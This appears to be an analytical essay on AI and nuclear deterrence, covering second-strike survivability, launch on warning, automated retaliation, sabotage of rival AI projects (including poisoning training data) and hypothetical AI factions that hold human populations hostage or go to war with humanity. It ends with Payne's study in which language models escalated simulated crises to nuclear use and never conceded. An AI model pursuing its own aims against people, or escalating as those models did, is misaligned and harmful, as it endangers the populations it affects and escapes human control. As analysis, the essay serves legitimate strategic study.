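Winter-Levy and Lalwani also allow that AI could advance very rapidly. The danger would then depend on whether AI improves faster than the defender can respond. A defender can see new satellites and interceptors being built and react to them, but it might not notice that its rival has become better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. Even then, they expect governments to take much longer to test the new system and change their plans than the breakthrough itself took.

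The blog essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between theirs and Pimpale's. It gives low odds to a disarming strike that relies only on finding and destroying weapons, and considers defences alone too expensive and too slow to build. It considers a combination of the two plausible, because the defences would only have to stop the weapons the strike missed. A country with a large lead might instead weaken its rival without a nuclear attack, through many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. On this view, a nuclear arsenal mostly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state can develop advanced AI itself and use it to protect its forces.

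The essay's forecasts therefore differ by country. The United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep the outcome of a first strike uncertain. Russia has a much larger arsenal but little AI, and the essay predicts that its economy will fall so far behind that the country might collapse politically, as the Soviet Union did. This forecast of economic decline does not show that anyone could destroy Russia's missiles.

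According to the essay, the smaller nuclear powers are the most vulnerable, and the calculation supports this. With the same 97 percent success rate against each launcher, the chance that none survives is 54 percent for 20 independent launchers, compared with one in 9,300 for 300 launchers. On average, 0.6 of the 20 would survive, few enough that even the present 44 interceptors would have a good chance of stopping the missiles.

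## How states act when they doubt their arsenal will survive

A government can fear a disarming strike that nobody could carry out. The attacker would need to be nearly certain of success and could not rehearse the strike. The threatened government needs only moderate doubt about its arsenal's survival to start building more weapons, putting them on higher alert and loosening the rules for firing them. Some of those changes make nuclear war more likely.

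### When striking first looks safer than waiting

Suppose a leader in a severe crisis believes there is a probability p that the enemy is about to attack. Let B be the harm the country would suffer if the enemy struck first, and A the harm from the enemy's weakened retaliation if the country struck first instead. Waiting carries an expected harm of p × B, and striking first carries a harm of A. A leader who cared only about limiting harm to their own country would strike first if

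p × B > A, which is the same as p > A / B

Suppose an attack with the enemy's whole arsenal would do 100 units of damage. If the weapons that survived a first strike could still do 50, a leader trying to minimize expected damage would strike first only if an enemy attack seemed more than 50 percent likely. If better sensors and more accurate warheads cut the surviving weapons' damage to 5, that threshold falls to 5 percent. Damage of 5 might still mean several destroyed cities, but in a bad enough crisis a leader could easily believe the chance of attack was one in twenty.

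Precautions can then provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Suppose the enemy, afraid for its weapons, sends its missile trucks out of their garrisons, and the leader's estimate of p rises from 3 to 10 percent. If A is 50, this changes nothing. If A is 5, the leader now has a reason to strike, and to do it quickly, because A will rise again once the trucks have scattered. Glaser and Fetter argued similarly in their 2016 article *Should the United States Reject MAD?* that an American ability to destroy most of China's nuclear force would give both countries an incentive to act quickly in a crisis.

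The formula understates how cautious leaders are likely to be. It leaves out the millions of foreigners a first strike would kill, and it treats A as known. If the leader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a hidden flaw in the plan would leave A at 50 instead of 5, the average value of A is 9.5 and the threshold nearly doubles. Many people would also rather take a chance on peace than choose a certain disaster.

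If the country with the weaker arsenal struck first, most of the enemy's weapons would survive, so its A might be 95 and its threshold 95 percent. It gains almost nothing from a large first strike. It is tempted instead to use its weapons before it loses them, for instance by firing a few early to frighten the stronger side into stopping. Glaser and Fetter list this kind of limited early use by China among the dangers of an American counterforce policy, along with accidental and unauthorized launches.

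### More missiles, higher alert and launch on warning

The simplest response to doubt is to build more launchers. If an attacker can destroy 97 percent of them, a country with 100 keeps three on average, and a country with 400 keeps twelve. But a rival struggles to tell missiles built to survive from missiles built to strike first. Silo missiles that carry several warheads look especially threatening and are also tempting targets, because an attacker can use two warheads to destroy three or more. In *The 700 Club*, the arms control specialist Lewis (2026) expects China's buildup to push Washington and then Moscow to build more, and he thinks such increases are hard to stop once governments have planned for them.

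Raising the alert level is faster and cheaper. Trucks leave their garrisons, more submarines sail, and crews load warheads normally kept in storage. More weapons would then survive an attack, which makes a first strike less attractive. But each step also looks like preparation for war, and crews are more likely to fire a loaded missile by mistake than one whose warhead is in a bunker.

Launch on warning protects silo-based missiles without new construction, but it requires a government to trust the alarm. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack and gives a false alarm on average once in ten years, or about one day in 3,650. In calm times, the government thinks the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in ten million, so when the alarm sounds, the odds are about 2,700 to one that it is false. In a severe crisis, a more fearful government may put that chance at one in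 a hundred, and the same alarm then seems about 97 percent likely to be real, even though the sensors have not improved.

False alarms are probably also more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and operators are tense. If they are ten times as common, the alarm is about 78 percent likely to be real, and a government that fires on it has more than a one-in-five chance of starting a nuclear war in response to a false alarm.

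During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a computer error and did not pass it up the chain of command. He could do so partly because he had some freedom to disbelieve the warning. A state that fears losing its arsenal has reason to remove that freedom, because an officer who doubts a warning delays its response by minutes.

### Delegated authority and automatic retaliation

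A government that fears its leaders could be killed can let more people give the order to fire. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) recounts how American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation means that killing one person no longer prevents retaliation, but it also means more people could launch wrongly. If twenty commanders could each fire independently, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful launch within a decade would be 18 percent.

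The Soviet Union went further with a partly automatic system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter. Once an officer had switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and the communications link to the leadership was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

A system that ensures retaliation even if the enemy kills the country's leaders can, in principle, make the country calmer. A leader who trusts it can wait out a doubtful warning. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based version because new weapons leave so little time to respond.

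The objections to relying on AI in decisions about nuclear retaliation are mostly about error. There is almost no data on nuclear war to train an AI system on. Soviet intelligence used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but fed it selected reports that tended to confirm what Soviet officials already believed. Its results contributed to a war scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. People also tend to trust a computer's conclusion too readily, so an officer at the end of the chain may not provide the check that Petrov did. An enemy might also hack the system to block retaliation or set it off.

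Schwartz and Horowitz tested another motive for automation, unrelated to survival. A nuclear threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, and automation could make it more believable because no person would have to decide to fire. In September 2023 they asked 800 members of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Everyone first read a vague warning. About half then read that Putin had threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon and would make the final decision himself. The other half read that an AI system would fire automatically.

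The share of respondents who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the warning rose from 35 percent after the vague threat to 56 percent after an explicit one. Compared with a threat under Putin's control, automation raised respondents' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use by 12 percentage points and of an accidental launch by 13. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording that left out the sentence saying a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

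Schwartz and Horowitz then tested the milder version on 117 British members of parliament. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether Putin or a computer controlled the weapon, but their support for defying the threat was about 9 points lower when a computer controlled it. One explanation Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that the MPs were less sure of their estimate for the computer, since nobody can bargain with it.

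Respondents were reacting to an imaginary crisis in which intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would find that hard to prove, and a system that might be a bluff does not credibly commit its owner to act. The surveys are reasonable evidence that some leaders would find automation tempting, but weak evidence of how much they would gain from it. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are not a reason to adopt it.

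### What leaders have promised about human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

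Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint text at the summit, in which they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

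Even a sincere promise of human control would rule out very little. Dead Hand would arguably comply, because it left the last decision to an officer in a bunker, and so would a president who had six minutes to approve a launch that software recommended. A useful agreement would have to cover how long the human has to decide, what information they see and whether they can refuse. In September 2026, China and the United States took a more practical step by agreeing to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help a government check a false alarm in time.

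### Why China is building more missiles

China's build-up is the best current test of whether states respond to doubt in this way. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter counted about 45 Chinese missiles that could reach American cities, and cited a forecast of slightly more than 100 ICBMs by 2030. Lewis says that the Pentagon counted 400 ICBMs by 2025 and that China is on pace for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

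Fear for the survival of its force is one plausible reason for China's nuclear buildup. For decades, China had a small arsenal that, according to Wu's model, might not have survived a first strike, while American warheads became more accurate and American sensors improved. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) judged that moderate growth in the number of American warheads would have little effect on China's ability to retaliate. It worried more that better American surveillance could find hidden silos or follow mobile missiles. China has since multiplied its mobile launchers, which fits this explanation.

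Silos can still make sense for a state that doubts its arsenal will survive, although accurate warheads threaten them most. Even empty silos would use up American warheads in an attack, and crews can fire missiles from silos quickly, which suits a country moving towards launch on warning.

China may also want the arsenal for political reasons. A force closer in size to America's could persuade Washington to treat China as an equal, or make an American president hesitate to intervene in a war over Taiwan. If so, China will keep building after its ability to retaliate is secure. Lewis sees no clear endpoint to the growth. That fits the political explanation, but a government that feared for its arsenal and expected American sensors and defences to keep improving would not announce an endpoint either. China may also simply be buying security that it always wanted and can now afford.

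How China handles its warheads is a better clue to its motives than how many it has. A government that wanted to threaten others would probably keep many warheads on missiles, ready to fire. China still stores nearly all of its warheads apart from their launchers, which looks more like insurance against attack, although the Pentagon's count of loaded silos suggests otherwise. Washington could test China's motives better by offering to limit missile defences and tracking satellites in return for limits on Chinese missiles. If fear is driving the build-up, Beijing should be interested. But the United States is expanding both its missile defences and its tracking satellites, so this can't be tested for now.

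China's 400 missiles look the same whether Beijing is frightened or ambitious, so American planners have to respond before they know which it is. Any missiles the United States adds to match them will give Beijing another reason to worry.

### Whether to keep the ability to limit damage

Lieber and Press favour keeping counterforce weapons. If deterrence failed, accurate weapons could reduce the damage an enemy could do, and a threat to strike missiles is easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities and lose one's own in return. They also distrust deep cuts, because a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets. The arithmetic supports this, since an attacker is far more likely to destroy every launcher in a force of 20 than in a force of 300.

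The two recommendations are in tension, though. Deep cuts are dangerous largely because other countries keep accurate counterforce weapons. If every nuclear power followed Lieber and Press's advice, each would keep the weapons that make its rivals afraid to disarm.

Glaser and Fetter take the opposite view of American policy towards China. They conclude that the United States should stop trying to preserve its ability to limit the damage from a Chinese attack, mainly because that ability is worth little, but also because China's mobile missiles could eventually defeat it. They judge that American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, could stop China from winning a major war in East Asia, and that the risk of escalation would help deter China. For a small benefit, the United States would pay for expensive sensors and defences, strain relations with China and make a crisis more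 dangerous.

Their article also shows how much the answer depends on what counts as limiting damage. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Officials calculated that this would take 200 one-megaton warheads, but they counted mainly blast. Later studies that included fire found that only 40 such warheads could kill a fifth of the American population. China's missiles in 2016 were equivalent to 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. By McNamara's standard, the United States could have denied China assured destruction by destroying about half of its force, which Glaser and Fetter thought well within American capabilities.

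The growth of China's arsenal has made that much harder. A 250-kiloton warhead flattens about 40 percent of the area a one-megaton warhead does, so about 100 of them would flatten as much as the 40 one-megaton warheads in the calculation. If each of China's 400 ICBMs carried one such warhead, the United States would have to destroy three-quarters of them to meet the 1960s standard, and more than 97 percent to leave fewer than Lieber and Press's dozen. Glaser and Fetter's technical judgement therefore looks stronger than when they made it, but their confidence in conventional forces looks weaker because China's navy and missile forces have also grown since 2016. An American who doubts that the United States could still win a conventional war over Taiwan has more reason to want a nuclear advantage, if one is still available.

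Other theorists think the whole argument is misplaced because even a few surviving weapons deter. No state has launched a disarming strike on a small, exposed arsenal, but this supports them less than it seems to, because the United States also held back from rivals that had no nuclear weapons. It left the Soviet Union alone during the American nuclear monopoly, and in the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon, but chose not to. Something other than nuclear retaliation restrained the United States in those cases, so small arsenals cannot fully explain the peace that followed.

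### After New START

New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, had warned that letting the treaty lapse could open an unconstrained arms race. Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, but Washington never formally answered. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which have since passed.

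Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, objected at a Senate hearing that the treaty covered only part of Russia's stockpile and none of China's, according to a report posted by the Los Alamos Study Group. Another State Department official said at the Hudson Institute that the United States had proposed multilateral talks instead. China has little incentive to join if the talks would keep its arsenal inferior, and the United States and Russia are unlikely to cut theirs to its level.

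Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers. None would have to dismantle anything. The latest official counts, from 2022, were 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, and Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if it loaded every launcher. He thinks satellites could check compliance without inspections. SORT, a 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia, is a partial precedent. The Atlantic Council (2026) notes that it had no verification provisions of its own. However, an earlier treaty's inspections were still in force then, and satellites can count China's silos more easily than they can show which ones hold missiles.

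The proposal would slow the growth that worries Washington and Moscow, but it would do less for survivability because it caps launchers, the targets in a disarming strike, but not the warheads aimed at them. Lewis himself expects the United States to respond to China first by adding warheads to its existing missiles. In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment quoted an estimate that, without the treaty's limits, the number of American warheads might grow by up to 22 percent, or about 340, by the late 2020s. That would be enough to aim two at half of China's present silos. Carnegie thought such growth would hardly affect China, but that was before China built its silo fields. Limits on warheads now matter more to China than they did then, though limits on sensors and missile defences, which no current proposal covers, probably matter most.

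### Artificial general intelligence and nuclear deterrence

AI could deepen all of these doubts at once. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. They argue that the first country to develop AGI would not rule the world if nuclear deterrence holds, contrary to what many commentators think, because conquering a country that can still retaliate would bring unacceptable losses. If AGI breaks deterrence, it endangers everyone, whoever develops it first.

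States are unsure whether their arsenals will survive. Nuclear weapons are old, fairly simple technology, and enemies cannot hack weapons that are not on a network. Physics also limits how much information about a submarine can travel through seawater. But an AI might find a way into the systems that transmit launch orders.

Even if deterrence held, it would protect only what a country would credibly fight a nuclear war over. A country that lost the AGI race could still defend its own territory, but might lose every proxy war. In Goldstein and Salib's example, the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

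Countries that fear for their arsenals may take desperate measures. A government might give many people the authority to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop it. A weak state might even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory to cause a nuclear winter, a severe global cooling that no missile defence could prevent. That threat is doubtful because, in the main scientific studies, nuclear winter comes mostly from the soot of burning cities, which explosions in a remote place would not produce.

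The most likely danger is that deterrence weakens without breaking. In the crisis model, leaders would behave differently before A reached zero. If AGI cut A from 50 to 20, the weaker country could still retaliate terribly, but the stronger one would consider a first strike when it saw a 20 percent chance of being attacked, rather than 50 percent. The desperate measures that Goldstein and Salib describe would start well before anyone could disarm a rival.

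### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some strategists would rather stop a rival's AI project than wait for the weapons it might produce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sought sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals' reasons include the fear that such AI could expose submarines and mobile launchers or provide a missile defence that stops all retaliation, and the fear that a state racing ahead could lose control of its AI, which would threaten every other state.

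Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks. A rival would start by spying on an AI developer's messages and staff. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make the computer chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physical attacks on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already live under the threat of such attacks, because data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building them underground would take three to five times as long.

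To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, put data centres far from cities, stop chip smuggling and agree not to fortify AI projects. They also suggest that AI inspectors could check a data centre and report only whether it was building a dangerous model, though they admit this is speculative.

Critics object that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is misleading. Nuclear retaliation answers an attack that has already happened, whereas sabotage would have to come first, based on a guess about what a rival's AI might become. AI also improves gradually, and the same data centre may train a new model and serve ordinary customers, so a government cannot easily specify what is forbidden. Stolen or copied models may survive the destruction of a data centre, and a project spread over many sites would be harder to stop. Sabotage might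 therefore only delay a rival and give it a reason to hide its next attempt.

The crisis model also applies to sabotaging a rival's superintelligence project. Suppose B is the harm if the rival gained sole control of superintelligence, and A is the harm from its response to sabotage. If A is 2 for a hidden cyberattack and B is 100, a government would attack any project with more than a 2 percent chance of success. Among projects at that threshold, it would sabotage 49 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Inspections could prevent many of these errors by giving governments better estimates, which makes them more important to the scheme than the weapons used to carry it out.

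The threat to bomb a rival's data centre also depends on survivable nuclear forces, because a state that carries it out needs a secure second strike to deter retaliation. It could act most safely while its own arsenal was secure. If the rival's AI had already begun to expose the state's launchers and submarines, the state would have the most reason to act just as it was losing its ability to deter retaliation.

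## AI factions that hold people hostage when retaliation can be prevented

So far, governments have owned the weapons and decided whether to use them. Suppose several AI factions did so instead. An AI faction is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that pursues its own aims against rivals. Each faction in this scenario is better than any human organisation at planning and engineering, and each can kill a population that another faction values, meaning that it would give something up to keep those people alive. A faction might value people because its developers trained it to protect one country's citizens, or because it needs workers to run its power stations and chip factories.

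No such factions exist, and hardly anyone has studied how they would treat populations they held hostage, so the reasoning here is conditional. Much of it comes from Cold War deterrence theory. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes that theory as still the richest body of thought on mutual vulnerability, but advises strategists to use it with discernment. Cold War theorists could assume that each side cared about its own cities. Whether AI factions would is an open question, and much of the reasoning here depends on the answer.

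### How many weapons must survive

Let G be what a faction would gain by disarming its rival, and H the worth to it of everything the rival's full retaliation would destroy. If a share s of the rival's retaliatory force survives the strike, the attacker loses about s × H. It is deterred only if

s × H > G

If G is 10, more than a tenth of the force must survive when H is 100, and more than half when H is 20.

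The crisis model for governments assumed that a leader strikes first out of fear. This condition adds a motive of gain, and the two combine easily. If the attacker sees a probability p that its rival is about to strike with full force, its expected loss from waiting is p × H, and deterrence holds only if s exceeds G/H + p.

| Worth of what full retaliation would destroy (H) | Share that must survive if G = 10 | Share that must survive if the attacker also sees a 20% chance of being attacked |
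|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 25% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% |
| 50 | 20% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 70% |
| 10 | no share is enough | no share is enough |

Erosion therefore ends deterrence sooner when the hostages matter less to the rival. Suppose 80 percent of a faction's weapons would survive an attack today, and its rival's sensors improve enough to halve that share every year. Deterrence lasts three years if the rival's H is 100, but only about eight months if it is 20.

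In the condition, damage is proportional to the number of surviving weapons, which understates the danger to the attacker. A victim with few weapons left would aim them at whatever the attacker values most. If a tenth of the force could destroy 40 percent of H, an attacker whose strike left that tenth would lose 40 units instead of 10.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the opposite extreme, in which a first strike either destroys the whole arsenal or fails and brings full retaliation. Let π be the chance of success and D the damage from retaliation. Leaving out the cost of the attack itself, the smallest prize worth attacking for is

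V = (1 − π) × D / π

For a prize of 10, the attacker needs a 91 percent chance of complete success if D, its loss from retaliation, is 100, but only 67 percent if D is 20. To reach those odds against 300 independent launchers, it must have about a 99.97 percent chance of destroying each launcher in the first case and 99.87 percent in the second. A faction with less to lose can therefore attack with weapons that fail about four times as often.

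### What happens to the people

Suppose factions A and B each value their own population at 100, and each can destroy the other's. At first, 90 percent of either arsenal would survive an attack and could destroy the same share of the attacker's population, so neither faction can credibly threaten war over anything worth less than 90 to it. Then A learns to find B's launchers, and only 5 percent of B's weapons would survive. A now risks losing 5 by attacking, while B still risks losing 90. A can therefore credibly threaten war over anything worth more than 5 to it, and B would rather concede anything worth less than 90 than fight.

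A has nearly freed its own population from the threat of retaliation, but it still holds B's population hostage. B's weapons no longer protect the people in its cities, so A can threaten them to extract concessions. At first A has a reason not to kill them, because carrying out the threat would end its leverage. Once B has surrendered its weapons and factories, that reason disappears, and the safety of B's people depends on whether A values them for their own sake.

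Hostages remain under pressure even when both sides can retaliate. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence does not end coercion, intense competition or even the risk of war. If only one side could retaliate, it could coerce the other much more, since it could repeat its demands.

B would have strong reasons to act before it reached that position, and most of its options would make people less safe. For example, it could place launchers among civilians. If A stood to gain 10 from a strike and lose 5 to retaliation, it would have reason to attack. If it also valued the civilians at 6, its total loss would be 11, and the strike would no longer be worthwhile. But this deters only an attacker that cares about the civilians. If A were indifferent to them, the launchers would be no safer and a strike would kill more people.

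B could also automate retaliation, which carries the risks of error that governments already face. Or it could turn to threats that an enemy cannot easily find or intercept because they do not depend on missiles. Such threats are usually hard to aim, so they would endanger the populations of factions that had no part in the conflict. A weaker faction that cannot protect its weapons therefore tends to put more people at risk.

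More accurate weapons make it possible to strike launchers with low-yield or conventional warheads, which may kill far fewer bystanders than the attacks Cold War planners considered. But this also removes one reason for a faction that cares about people to hold back, and so makes a disarming strike more likely.

AI factions could also make crises much shorter. Software can evaluate a warning in seconds, so a faction could launch most of its missiles before an enemy's warheads landed. That raises s, but people would have no time to find out whether the warning was real, little chance to intervene, and less time to reach shelter. Suppose five factions each receive one false alarm a year, and their software mistakes one false alarm in a thousand for a real attack. Over twenty years there would be 100 false alarms and about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistaken launch.

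### Data centres and backups as hostages

An AI faction may care much less about people than about its own hardware. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal for sabotage between states already targets data centres, and factions could threaten one another's data centres in the same way. If data centres replaced cities as the main hostages, only people living far from them would be safer.

Data centres may not be good hostages either. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argued that AIs fear destruction less because their owners can restore them from backup. The reader wrote that such an AI might accept losing 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, since the remaining 1 percent could rebuild without opposition.

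The chance of destroying all of an AI faction's backups is calculated much like the chance of destroying all of a country's missile launchers. The files that define an AI model are small enough to copy and hide. If a faction keeps 20 copies in separate places and an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 20 is only 12 percent.

A stored copy of an AI can do nothing until it has chips and electricity. If 1 percent of a faction's chips survived a war and a third faction kept half as many as the first had before it, the restored AI would start fifty to one behind. The reader's argument also requires the enemy to lose everything, but the enemy can hide backups too. Backups therefore give a faction less to fear from war, but they also make it harder to eliminate an enemy for good. Their effect on deterrence depends on what the faction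 values. A faction that cares only whether some copy eventually achieves its aims would lose little in a war it was sure to win, while one that cares about its running systems, its factories or its place among the factions would lose a great deal.

The essay argued in reply that the main factor is how easily a rival can threaten the things an agent values. Agents that care mainly about the distant future, can rebuild quickly and tolerate risk would need a smaller military lead before attacking than a democracy that cares about its citizens. The essay also warned that once machines do the work, a state no longer needs its civilians for production or defence, and its human leaders may find it easier to gamble with their safety. According to the essay, the likely result is brinkmanship and seizures of resources more than deliberate nuclear war.

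This incentive would directly affect the balance between AI factions. Suppose a faction's H is 100, made up of 60 for the workers it needs and 40 for its data centres and factories. Robots then replace most of the workers, and the faction spreads its hardware over many sites and stores backups, until the workers and the hardware are each worth only 10. The faction's H has fallen to 20, and the share of its rival's weapons that must survive to deter it has risen from a tenth to a half, without any improvement in sensors or warhead accuracy.

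If no faction valued or needed a group of people, threatening them would achieve nothing, so they would stop being hostages. They would still be in danger, because no faction would lose anything by killing them in an attack on something else.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

War destroys things that both sides want, so two rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses this idea, which political scientists call the bargaining model of war, to examine why AIs and people might fight anyway. It considers AIs with roughly human-level power, because Goldstein thinks strategic models do not apply when one side is overwhelmingly stronger. For the same reason, the model suits a contest between AI factions of similar strength better than one between a faction and humanity.

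Two sides, A and B, divide resources worth 1. War destroys a share d and gives the rest to the winner. If A wins with probability p, war is worth p × (1 − d) to A and (1 − p) × (1 − d) to B. With even odds and 20 percent destroyed, war is worth 0.4 to each, so both would rather accept any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight.

Goldstein's first cause of war is disagreement about who would win. If war would destroy 20 percent of the pot and each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division of the pot gives both that much. If war would destroy more than half of the pot, a settlement exists even when both sides are certain of victory, because each expects less than half of the pot from fighting. If a precise disarming strike cuts d to 5 percent, disagreement is enough to cause war once the two sides' estimates of their own chances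 add up to more than about 105 percent. The destructiveness of nuclear war has therefore allowed rivals to overestimate their chances and still have a settlement available, and accurate weapons reduce how much they can overestimate them.

Some of Goldstein's reasons for expecting disagreement about who would win apply only to people. He expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile and so to overrate humanity's chances. AI factions would not assume this, and if they analysed evidence in similar ways, their estimates might be closer. But they would still have no record of earlier wars to learn from, and each side could gain by bluffing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capability as they count planes or missiles. They also warn that a side might enter a confrontation without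 knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. In the deterrence condition, the victim would believe that s was 0.8 while the attacker knew that it was 0.05. The attacker might be unable to correct that belief, because revealing the intrusion would let the victim repair the damage.

The second cause is a shift in power, and it applies fully to AI factions. Suppose B has an even chance of winning now but expects only a 10 percent chance from next year on. War now is worth 0.4 a year to B. If B waits, A can later limit it to 0.08 a year, because war would then be worth only that much to B. Even if A offered B the whole pot this year, B would receive 1.16 over three years (1 + 0.08 + 0.08), compared with 1.2 from fighting now. Over ten years the figures are 1.72 and 4, and the gap keeps growing, so a faction that plans for centuries has the most to lose by waiting. A cannot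 solve this by promising to be generous later, since nothing would force it to keep the promise.

AI development could produce such shifts in power quickly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research, because each improvement speeds up the next. Goldstein adds that the most natural subject for a bargain, a limit on how far an AI may improve itself, also affects future power, so even a partial concession would allow some shift.

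His third cause concerns limits on war. Two enemies may both want to spare cities, but each will do so only if it expects the other to do the same. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. So holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too.

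Human enemies have often managed this by relying on obvious boundaries, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Each side knows that breaking the rule exposes its own people to the same treatment. Goldstein argues that such boundaries are missing between AIs and people, since there may be no AI civilians to hold hostage and data centres may stand inside human cities. His suggested remedies include a separate territory for AIs and a published "price list", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which would match each human city with a computing cluster.

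Two AI factions would find such boundaries much more easily, because both own data centres, chip factories and backups. They could agree to spare one another's data centres, and each could retaliate in kind if the other cheated. A similar rule would protect populations only if both factions had people they wanted to keep alive. If only one did, the other could attack cities without risking retaliation in kind.

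### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises (Payne 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

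On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action, and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options running from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. At nuclear levels, each action also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one.

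In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. In 76 percent, the crisis escalated to threats against cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concession or retreat. The mildest action any model chose, about 7 percent of the time, was to return to the positions held before the crisis.

Threats seldom worked. After an action at the nuclear level, which could be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the opponent backed down 25 percent of the time. After actual nuclear use, it backed down 18 percent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another. Two copies of Claude playing each other reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, even though each rated the other's threats as highly credible.

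Deadlines greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In games without a deadline, it usually held back, and it lost all four games it played against the other models. In games with a fixed last turn, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. A model that looks safe in one test may therefore behave quite differently when it is about to lose for good.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it. It did so by the fourth turn of a scenario in which players were told that their enemy was about to attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the same scenario, Claude began cautiously, reasoning that the intelligence it had been given was only moderately reliable. In the other two wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, and the game's accident rule raised it to all-out war.

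The blog post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the design for this reason. Accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and 46 occurred in the 21 games. Payne's totals include them, so some of the recorded nuclear use was not the model's decision. The post notes that the game rewarded aggression, and that no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11 percent of its actions. The 95 percent figure includes any game in which a nuclear weapon was used even once.

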